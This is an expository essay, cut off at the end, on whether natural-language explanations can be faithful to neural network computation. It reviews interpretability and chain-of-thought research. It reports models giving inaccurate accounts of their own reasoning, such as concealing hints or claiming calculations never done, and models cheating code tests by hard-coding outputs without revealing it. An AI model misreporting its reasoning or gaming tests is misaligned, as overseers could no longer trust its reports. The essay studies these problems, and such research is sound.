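# Whether a natural-language explanation can be faithful to distributed neural computation

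## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Chatbots run on language models, which are networks that take in a text and produce the next word or fragment of a word, over and over. People who depend on such a system often want to know why it gave a particular answer, and most of them want the reason in ordinary language. A verbal explanation is an account in ordinary language of how a network produced an output, or of what one of its internal states does. It is short, proceeds one sentence at a time, and uses concepts that people already had, whereas the network does a vast amount of arithmetic, much of it at once, that was shaped by a training procedure rather than by those concepts. Researchers disagree about whether a verbal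 explanation can be true of this arithmetic. Some of the disagreement is about terms, because "explanation" and "faithful" each have several meanings.

### Networks, activations and distributed representation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an entry on the movement that models the mind with neural networks, describes a network as a set of units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The units are arranged in layers, with hidden units between the input and output units. To find its own value, a unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the products. A simple rule then adjusts the sum, for instance by setting it to zero unless it passes a threshold. A unit that receives 1 and 3 over connections with weights 2 and −0.5 gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and sends that value onward if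 it passes the threshold. All the units in a layer do this kind of calculation in parallel on the same input.

A training program, not a person, sets a neural network's weights. In backpropagation, the most widely used supervised training method, the weights start at random values. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would bring the two closer. After enough rounds, the network does the task without anyone having written down the rule it follows.

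A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) points out that in a network where signals only run forward, one layer's activation fully determines everything the network computes afterwards. Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate list for each fragment of the text, so in a transformer it is all of a layer's lists together that determine the later computation. Any information from the input that the network will still use must be somewhere in those numbers, which is why researchers want to put them into words.

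The simplest arrangement would be one unit for each thing the network needs to represent. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and contrasted it with a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units encodes each item and each unit helps to encode many items.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows an example from the neuroscience literature in which units that are either on or off encode coloured shapes. A local code gives the green square its own unit. In one of the distributed codes, units A and B switched on together mean green, and D and E together mean square. No single unit stands for the green square, or even for green, because A and B also help to encode other colours. If B and C together meant red, an observer who saw only that B was on could not tell green from red.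 An even denser code fits all the coloured shapes into four units, which have sixteen possible on-off combinations. Colour and shape are features here, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. A layer holds features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

Networks develop distributed codes during training without anyone designing the codes in advance. NETtalk, a 1987 network, learned to pronounce written English. It represented vowels and consonants with two characteristic patterns, each spread across all its hidden units, and had no dedicated unit for either.

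Hinton and his co-authors also described what happens when a network of this kind learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights that carry the effects of the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern overlaps with it, the same change makes the network more likely to produce the result that gorillas like onions. The sentence "it has learned that chimpanzees like onions" is true, but it omits the effect on gorillas, and the network doesn't store the fact in any single place. Hinton and his colleagues saw distributed representations as one way of implementing the more abstract schemes of cognitive psychology, not as a rival to them, and did not conclude that ordinary concepts are useless for describing such systems. They added that the abstract schemes might capture only the coarse features of what the underlying mechanism can do, and much of the present argument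 is about how coarse those features are.

### Intervening on an internal state

Observing an activation shows what it correlates with. To find out what the activation does, an experimenter has to perform an intervention, which means changing the activation directly, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and seeing what happens to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole phrase, or it might have worked out Texas first and then the capital of Texas. The researchers found a group of features that seemed to represent Texas, and they used a matching prompt about Oakland to find a group for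 California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, swapping them would have made no difference. Other interventions were also consistent with the two-step explanation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but mostly left unchanged the features that prompt the model to name a capital. The researchers had found these features in a substitute network that is easier to read but imitates the model imperfectly. However, they made the changes in the model itself and gave most weight to the effects on its output. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so the explanation "it worked out the state and then the capital" is true but incomplete.

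### Four kinds of verbal explanation

Texts that people offer as explanations of a network differ in who wrote them and in what they are about.

A rationale gives reasons for an answer after the answer has been produced. It may be written by the model itself, when a user asks how it reached the answer, or by a separate program. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a separate program for an agent that plays the arcade game *Frogger*. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud as they played, turned the remarks into a grammar of typical explanations, and trained a translation network to turn a game state and a move into a sentence. The sentences matched the right rule of the grammar 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map, against about 20 per cent at best for always choosing the most common kind. That score measures agreement with the reasons a human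 player would have given, and does not depend on how the agent chose its moves. Ehsan and colleagues wanted explanations "as if a human had performed the behavior", to foster users' confidence and rapport, and did not require them to reflect the real decision process.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model will typically write out Pythagoras's theorem, get 13 for the long side, and add the three sides to get 30. A language model's earlier words are input for its later ones, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. But the answer can also come from elsewhere. If the prompt contains the false line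 "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its final step without mentioning where it came from.

A label is a name or short description for a component, such as "Texas" in the experiment above. A person or a language model looks at passages of text on which a feature becomes active and writes down what they seem to have in common. Unlike a rationale, a label describes what a part of the network does across many inputs, whatever answer the network gives. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations", but they fixed them before measuring the effects of their interventions, so the measurements could have shown the labels to be wrong.

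The newest kind of explanation is text generated from an activation. Researchers train a language model to take in the numbers from inside a network and describe them in plain language. Barez and his co-authors mention two such methods, LatentQA and activation oracles, and say this approach gives only coarse-grained or correlational information. Correlational information is a concern because the text may report something that can be inferred from the numbers but that the network never uses.

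### Faithful, plausible, correct, sincere

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The *Frogger* sentences are meant only to be plausible. That may be harmless in a game, but Jacovi and Goldberg ask readers to imagine a judge who sees a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the program's real reasons. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

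Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot test its faithfulness, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people do better work with explanations than without them does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and distrust the others, so their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the system relied on.

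Whether an explanation is faithful is also separate from whether the answer is correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer will describe the mistake that led to it. Barez and colleagues describe a pattern in which the model reaches a correct answer despite an error in its written reasoning. In their example, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then continues with 13 and gets the perimeter right. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different perimeter.

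Sincerity is the easiest of these to mistake for faithfulness, because in people the two often go together. A sincere speaker says what he believes, but he can be wrong about why he acted. Barez and his co-authors cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their choices, unaware of the real causes. Someone who makes up an excuse may also name the true cause by luck. Faithfulness depends on the text and the process, not on what the speaker believed, so one can ask whether a language model's account of itself is faithful without first settling whether the model believes anything.

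The definition leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how one would compare it with a description, as Jacovi and Goldberg themselves point out. They found that published tests rested on unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That can hardly be right as stated, because one program could add numbers by carrying digits and another by looking sums up in a table, and the two could agree on every sum. Barez and his co-authors instead call an explanation faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simpler causal model that gives the same results as the detailed one under corresponding interventions. On this view, an explanation must identify the factors that mattered but need not describe every internal step.

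### What words can do and what models say

Whether any text could be faithful to what a network computes is a separate question from whether the texts that models now write about themselves are faithful. Most of the experimental evidence bears on the second question. Chen and colleagues, whose work Barez and his co-authors review, inserted an answer into the prompt and checked whether a model that adopted it said so in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones, and other researchers have warned that such tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

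Even if the rates were zero, it would not follow that words cannot faithfully describe what a network computes. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined features for ordinary addition with features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That account was unfaithful, but the researchers who discovered this reported it in English, and even the rough description of the features given here is closer to what the network did than the model's own account.

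Training also makes a difference. Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which had special training in reasoning, mentioned hints in its prompts 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. A limit on what language can express would not explain such a gap between two language models.

Good results would not settle the question of principle either. A model that mentioned every hint might still omit other factors that influenced its answer, as Barez and his co-authors note, and the other steps in its stated reasoning might have had no effect on the answer.

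Those who think no text could be wholly faithful therefore need an argument about networks and words, and some have offered one. Barez and his co-authors hold that a single narrative can capture at most one of the many causal pathways that run in parallel. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that we will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, because any explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. If that reasoning is sound, it applies as much to an explanation by a careful researcher with full access to the network as to a chatbot's description of itself.

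## The argument from parallel computation

Barez and colleagues explain unfaithful chains of thought partly by a mismatch between parallel computation and sequential text. The argument has four premises:

1. A language model reaches its output by several pathways at once.
2. A verbal explanation is a single sequence of statements.
3. A single sequence can capture at most one of the pathways.
4. The pathways that it leaves out also affected the output.

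If all four are true, every verbal explanation of such a model omits causes that mattered. Better training would not help, because the mismatch would come from the transformer architecture. Barez and colleagues expect it to persist in models of every size, although they acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from small ones.

The question "24 ÷ 3 = ?" illustrates the argument. A model may write out a long division while several of its attention heads, the transformer components that carry information between positions in the text, simultaneously recall the answer as a memorised fact, place the numbers in the eight times table and compute the quotient. This example only describes what the heads could be doing. Evidence that models really compute this way has to come from cases in which researchers traced the pathways.

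### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To learn what each feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted those that activated it. A feature that responds to sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a last digit appears as evenly spaced lines.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that a model adds 36 and 59 by two routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the approximate route, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model has memorised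 the addition table for single digits, as many people do. The approximate route leaves several candidates around 92, and the exact route allows 5, 15, 25 and so on. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

The model's explanation described carrying the 1. It might have used that method in the conversation and a different one on the bare sum, so the researchers also traced how it produced the 95 in the conversation. They found the same features as in the bare sum.

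The researchers also tested the feature for 6 plus 9 by intervention. It was active in many texts that contain no explicit sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. *Polymer* was founded in 1960 and published one volume a year, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

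This is good evidence that one model uses parallel pathways for one kind of task, but it's hard to know how typical that is. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those. The method probably works best where there are few pathways, so the computation behind other answers may be more complex than the addition.

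Models do not do everything in parallel, however. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a model finishing a rhyming couplet picked out candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the line, and then wrote towards one of them. The researchers had expected it to use two parallel paths, one to make the last word rhyme and another to make it fit the sense. The layers also run in a fixed order when a model produces a single word, which is how the model in the Dallas example could get to Texas first and then to Austin.

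### Several routes to one written step

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides the direct evidence for chains of thought, though from an older and smaller model. It studied Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. Because the words are made up, the model cannot have learned the answers in training. It writes out a chain of thought, which the researchers divided into ten steps. At each step the model chooses what to consider next, copies a statement or draws an inference.

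The researchers found that the attention heads they had identified as important for inference could also handle the choosing and the copying, although they had thought it natural to expect a separate set of heads for each kind of step. The model kept more than 90 per cent of its accuracy with only about 400 of its 1,024 heads working.

They then looked for the heads that supply the answer at each step, by translating each head's output directly into the word it most strongly promoted. Several heads, all in the second half of the network, supplied the same answer at once. The researchers traced some of the information in these heads to the question, some to the chain that the model had already written, and some to the solved examples at the start of the prompt. A head that takes the word from a solved example supplies the right answer only by luck, since the same invented word played a different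 part there. The mix of sources also changed from step to step. At the start, the chain did not yet contain the answer, so the model had to find it elsewhere, whereas at the inference steps some heads took it from text that the model had written earlier.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the different pathways carry out different algorithms, based on where the heads collect the answer. They did not swap the contents of one pathway and observe the effect, so their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than that of the *Polymer* experiment. Their finding that several heads supply the same answer at once does not depend on this inference, and studies of other models suggest something similar. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that models often work on a problem directly from the question while also following the written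 steps, and that the two processes meet in the later layers.

The claim that models use several pathways at once therefore seems safe, at least for the tasks that researchers have examined.

### When one route stands in for another

The two addition routes only work together. In other cases, one route is enough, and a second can take over if the first fails. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this the hydra effect, in which other components of a network make up for one that researchers switch off.

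Barez and colleagues give the square root of 144 as an example. A model may simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for taking roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training. If someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from the model's chain of thought, the model still answers 12. They take this to show that the deleted step had little effect on the answer.

Redundancy makes that inference unsafe. Suppose two people throw stones at a window and either stone alone would have broken it. The window would still break without either one of the stones, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed to the damage. Barez and colleagues count a reasoning step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation would leave the answer unchanged. Under a rule like that, both stones are irrelevant, and so is any pathway that has a backup.

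To find out whether the model used a step, a researcher must either block both the step and its backup or examine what the step contributes while everything is running. Dutta and colleagues did the latter, searching for parallel pathways without switching any off.

So redundancy makes it harder to discover what a network did, but not harder to describe it. An ordinary English sentence can cover both the pathway that was used and the backup: "The model retrieved the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, and another pathway would have produced 12 if it had not." People describe each other in the same way, for example when they say that a goalkeeper saved a shot that a defender would have cleared anyway.

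### Whether a sequence can describe things that happen together

The weak point of the argument is the premise that a single sequence can capture at most one pathway. Events that a text describes one after another need not happen one after another. The instruction "fry the onions while the pasta boils" is a single sequence of words, but it describes two things that happen at once.

The addition circuit is a good test because everyone agrees that its computation is parallel. Anthropic's plain-English description is that one path approximates the sum while another computes the last digit, and the two results are then combined. This description covers both parallel paths and is specific enough to test. If it is correct, damaging the last-digit path, for instance, should leave the model with answers of about the right size but unreliable last digits.

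Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, had already done something similar for a much smaller network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers and found that it splits the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different algorithms for different digit positions. Their detailed explanation of the algorithm also covered a rare kind of sum on which the network does badly. Barez later became lead author of the argument against sequential explanations, and this earlier paper is a fairly good counterexample to it.

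The premise that every verbal explanation is a single sequence can be read in two ways. If "single sequence" means words in a row, the premise is true, but such a sequence can still describe many pathways. A defender could reply that the premise concerns narratives, such as a chain of thought, which usually takes the form "first I do this, then I do that". A narrative of that form may well have room for only one line of events, but an explanation doesn't have to take that form, so the premise is false on this reading.

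### What is left of the argument

One claim that survives concerns what models write. Barez and colleagues say that, to keep their output concise and plausible, models often produce a single narrative and leave out the other pathways. There is plenty of evidence that models tend to write this way.

But the parallel structure of the computation doesn't explain the habit very well, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its sum shows. The first part of the account, that 6 and 9 make 15, somewhat resembles the exact route. The rest, about carrying the 1 and adding the tens, matches neither route the researchers found. Barez and colleagues put this case in a category for which they call the chain "lossy, not false", which seems too generous. The account would be lossy if it had only left out the approximate route, but it replaced that route with a procedure that, as far as the tracing shows, did not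 take place.

Anthropic suggests a better explanation. The model learned to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations, but it had to learn to do sums internally without such text to copy, so it developed its own methods. If that is right, the fault comes from how the model learned to explain itself, and different training might correct it.

The argument also raises a real difficulty when many pathways affect one another. If ten pathways each added a fixed amount to the output, ten sentences could describe them. If each pathway's effect depended on which others were active, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider, and with twenty pathways there would be more than a million.

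Lindsey and colleagues found a small example of such dependence. When the model is given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying "9", as they would for the bare sum. If other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the same features also pass the 9 on to the next step, and the model answers 27. An explanation can describe this dependence with a single "unless". Their medical examples were less tidy. When given a patient's symptoms and asked what to check next, the model often followed steps a doctor would recognise, but it also seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some sounder than others. A text that listed hundreds of these rules with all their conditions might be accurate, but few people could use it.

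When an explanation would have to list too many conditions to be readable, the difficulty comes from their number, not from their occurring at the same time. A strictly sequential calculation with a million steps would be just as hard to explain readably, and two simultaneous pathways are easy to describe. The remaining objection is therefore about length, and it applies whether or not the network computes in parallel.

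The argument also assumes that the omitted pathways mattered. Under the definition Barez and colleagues use, an explanation could leave out a pathway with a negligible effect and still be faithful. To show that an omission makes an explanation unfaithful, one therefore has to measure what the missing pathways contributed, not just count them.

### A chain of thought as part of the computation

Unlike an explanation of the addition circuit, a chain of thought is not separate from the computation it describes, because the model uses the text it has already generated to produce what comes next. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers regard the chain, on hard problems, as the computation itself in a form people can read. If those researchers are right, the mismatch between explanation and computation disappears, because both are sequences of sentences.

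Models probably need the chain of thought for some problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations one after another in a single pass. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from there. Dutta and colleagues cite a proof by Feng and colleagues that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly solve arithmetic problems of growing size, but can solve them if it writes out the steps.

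A language model produces each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a parallel pass. The network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, processes it layer by layer with many components working side by side, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is therefore a sequence of results, each produced by this kind of computation. If a model writes "36 + 59 = 95" in the middle of a longer problem and then uses the 95, the chain accurately records an intermediate result and its place in the calculation, but not how the network got from 36 and 59 to 95.

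Later passes also use more than the words already written. An attention head reads the numbers that the network computed at earlier positions in the text, and these can contain intermediate results that the model never wrote down. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models produced meaningless filler, such as dots, in place of reasoning. With suitable training, the models could then solve problems that they had previously failed, so they must have been doing useful computation that the dots did not show.

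Individual steps in a chain of thought can still be true. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Anthropic found features for taking the square root of 64, the intermediate step that the chain of thought described. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily calculate, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. The two chains of thought read much alike, and researchers could distinguish them only by examining the network's internal computation.

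### Cutting and corrupting the chain

If a model uses its chain of thought, changing the chain should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the model's chains short after each sentence and asked for an answer at every point. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there and then asked for the answer.

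One question described a fictional people, 30 per cent of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24 per cent have at least four. The model's chain of reasoning multiplied the two figures and correctly arrived at 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in that chain, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. It had plainly followed the corrupted text, even though the question still gave the correct figure.

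The results varied widely between sets of questions. On algebra word problems like this one, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Greater reliance on the chain where the model could not manage without it can explain at most part of this difference. It fits the algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 28 per cent without a chain to 43 per cent with one, and the easiest science questions, where accuracy was 96 per cent either way. But on a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the model's answers still depended on the chain more than they did in any other set except the algebra.

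Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their chains of thought than smaller ones did on most of the tasks. This fits the idea that a model stops needing the text once it can do the work in a single pass, and suggests that the chain is most likely to be part of the computation on problems that are hard for the model.

Neither outcome of these tests is conclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the chain of thought, or it may have used it but been able to reach the same answer another way. If the answer changes, the edit may have disrupted the model because the new text is unlike anything it would have written, as Barez and colleagues point out.

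Lanham's team also tested whether the chain of thought helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with dots brought no gain in accuracy, so extra processing alone did not explain the benefit in this model, which had not been specially trained to use filler. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the model was probably not relying on a private code in its wording. These results may not hold for current models, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's chains of thought had become less legible.

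### Measuring what passes through the chain

Experiments that plant mistakes or hints need a new design for every kind of task. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) proposed measures that apply to any task. These measures test whether the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the chain of thought or goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

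Call the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A. Jia and colleagues require a faithful chain to be sufficient, complete and necessary. The chain is sufficient if H(A | C) is low, where H(A | C) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about the answer after reading only the chain. It is complete if I(P; A | C), the information the prompt adds about the answer once the chain is known, is close to zero. This quantity is large if a hint in the prompt settled the answer and the chain gives no sign of it. The chain is necessary if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the chain changes the answer. A chain can be sufficient but not necessary, as when a model has already settled on its answer and then writes out a flawless derivation.

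To measure sufficiency, the researchers gave the chain to a separate model and calculated how uncertain it was about the answer. They measured completeness and necessity in two ways. First, they blocked the use of either the prompt or the chain in computing the answer and measured how far the answer's probabilities shifted. Second, they calculated how much a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token would affect the answer. They then compared the prompt's share of the total with the chain's.

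One check compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, without using any information about which model had mentioned the hint. The necessity measure gave the opposite ranking, because Qwen's answers shifted less when access to the chain was blocked.

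Ranking two models correctly is weak evidence for a measure, since a random ranking would be correct half the time. Jia and colleagues attribute the one incorrect ranking to a bias in the measure. Redundancy could have the same effect, because a model that can also reach its answer directly from the prompt will change its output little when it loses access to the chain of thought.

The training experiments are more informative. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for correct answers and adjusts its weights accordingly, whether or not the model reached those answers through its chain of thought. The experiments tested four modified methods that favour answers reached through the chain. In the most consistent of these, called CoT Gradient, only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the weight updates.

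The first experiment used arithmetic problems that came with a guess from "a Stanford professor", which was right three times out of four. Under ordinary training, a small model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. All four modified methods made the guess appear in the chain of thought much more often. When the researchers changed the guess in the prompt or in the chain, the ordinary model's answers followed the prompt more closely. After training with CoT Gradient, the answers depended at least as much on the chain, so the added mentions did affect them.

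In a second task the model had to repair faulty computer code, and could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs for the visible tests. Models cheated under every training method, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. The chain of thought almost never revealed the cheating after ordinary training or one of the modified methods, but it did so far more often after the other three.

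In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a larger model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only after training. The model trained with CoT Gradient solved ordinary problems as well as its conventionally trained counterpart, and the two followed wrong hints about equally often. But when the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, its chain of thought showed this at least implicitly about 90 per cent of the time, whereas the conventionally trained model's chain of thought mentioned hints less and less often as training went on.

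The models in each comparison had the same parallel architecture and differed only in their training. So architecture alone cannot determine how much a chain of thought leaves out, which weakens the case that parallel computation causes unfaithful chains. But these measures treat getting from prompt to chain as one step and getting from chain to answer as another. A chain could do perfectly on all of them without showing how the network arrived at any particular line. To find that out, researchers have to trace what happens within a single pass, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the sum.

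## The argument from superposition

Lindsey and colleagues could explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers only because they had found features inside it that they could name, such as one for sums ending in 5. Finding them is hard because most units in a language model, called neurons, respond to several unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) attributes neurons' lack of a single meaning to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. This supports a second argument against verbal explanation. If neurons have no single meaning and features overlap, neurons can't be translated into words one by one, and the features interfere with one another in ways that ordinary language has no names for.

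### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 in this plane, and switching the feature on moves the point in the arrow's direction. Measuring how far the point lies in that direction reads the feature back. Two features at right angles do not affect each other's readings, but a third cannot be at right angles to both, so it affects the reading of at least one of them.

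*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that represents three features as arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is fully on, its reading is 1, but the other two features read −0.5 although they are off. Researchers call these false readings interference. Many networks apply a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it removes the interference and makes all three readings exactly correct.

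If features 1 and 2 are both fully on, each gets a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and feature 3 gets −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. An explanation based on these readings names the correct active features but understates their strengths. When the strengths are less even, it can also misidentify the active features. If feature 1 is fully on and feature 2 is at a quarter strength, feature 2 gets a reading of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so it seems to be off.

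These errors come from the method of reading, since someone who knew that at most two features were on could calculate their true strengths from the same point. But if all three features are on at equal strength, the arrows cancel out and the point is at zero. It would also be at zero if all three were off, so no method of reading can tell these two cases apart.

Such confusions do little harm if they are rare. Suppose two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and each is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the other. Both are on, and cancel out, for only one input in ten thousand. If the network instead gave the whole dimension to one feature, it would miss the other feature every time that feature was on, which is one input in a hundred.

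Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually on, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in pairs with opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

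### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons this takes. In their main case, a network receives many yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at once, and computes the logical ANDs of many pairs of them in parallel. For example, a "red car" feature might be on only when "red" and "car" are both on. Both the inputs and the results are in superposition.

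Adler and Shavit proved that a network computing m ANDs needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters (the adjustable numbers, such as weights). They also designed a network that makes no errors and uses on the order of √m × log m neurons and m × (log m)² parameters, so the lower bound is close to what is achievable. Computing a hundred times as many ANDs takes somewhat more than ten times as many neurons. Storing m features takes far fewer neurons, as few as on the order of log m, so doubling a layer's neurons can square the number of features it stores.

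The lower bound comes from counting. The same architecture has to be able to compute any ordered list of m ANDs, depending on its weights. Specifying one of these lists takes about m log m bits, and the weights have to hold those bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so n must be at least about the square root of m log m. Shi and colleagues point out that this bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list, and that a network built for one particular list could be smaller.

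Adler and Shavit's result reduces the vocabulary an explanation might need. If storage were the only limit, the number of features could be exponential in the number of neurons, far more than the number of words in any dictionary. Under their assumptions, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ignoring constant factors, that is still several million features for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

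### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Adler and Shavit designed their network by hand, so it is unclear whether training produces anything similar. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a small trained network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others. They called this compressed computation.

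In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to a side effect of the network's design. A connection that carried the inputs around the neurons to the output also mixed them slightly, so the network was in effect learning a different task, the 100 functions plus the mixing. The advantage disappeared without the mixing, and a network that had learned with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as the researchers continued its training without it.

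In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the connection and changed the training penalty. Heimersheim had also worked on the critique. Under the usual penalty, the square of the error, the network still learned only half of the functions. Under the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions.

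The researchers tested this description by copying the values that one feature produced on its neurons onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output then became the network's strongest. They also rebuilt the network from three numbers and a list of the neurons each feature uses. The rebuilt network's error was about 13 per cent above the trained network's, whereas ignoring half of the functions gave an error about 28 times as large.

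Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs and found an even more thoroughly shared solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output. To compute the AND of two inputs, the output layer adds the activations of neurons that both inputs excite or both inhibit, and subtracts the activations of neurons that one excites and the other inhibits. The result is large only if both inputs are on. Other active inputs add interference, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas gave each input and output its own unit, so only the neurons in between were shared.

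Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least in small networks with a suitable task and penalty. Nobody has established how much of a large language model works this way. But superposition does not make a computation impossible to describe in words. The neurons in these two networks have no meanings of their own, yet a few sentences about patterns of neurons describe what the networks do. The researchers knew the features in advance because they had designed the tasks, whereas in a language model someone has to find the features first.

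### Labels for single neurons

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity.

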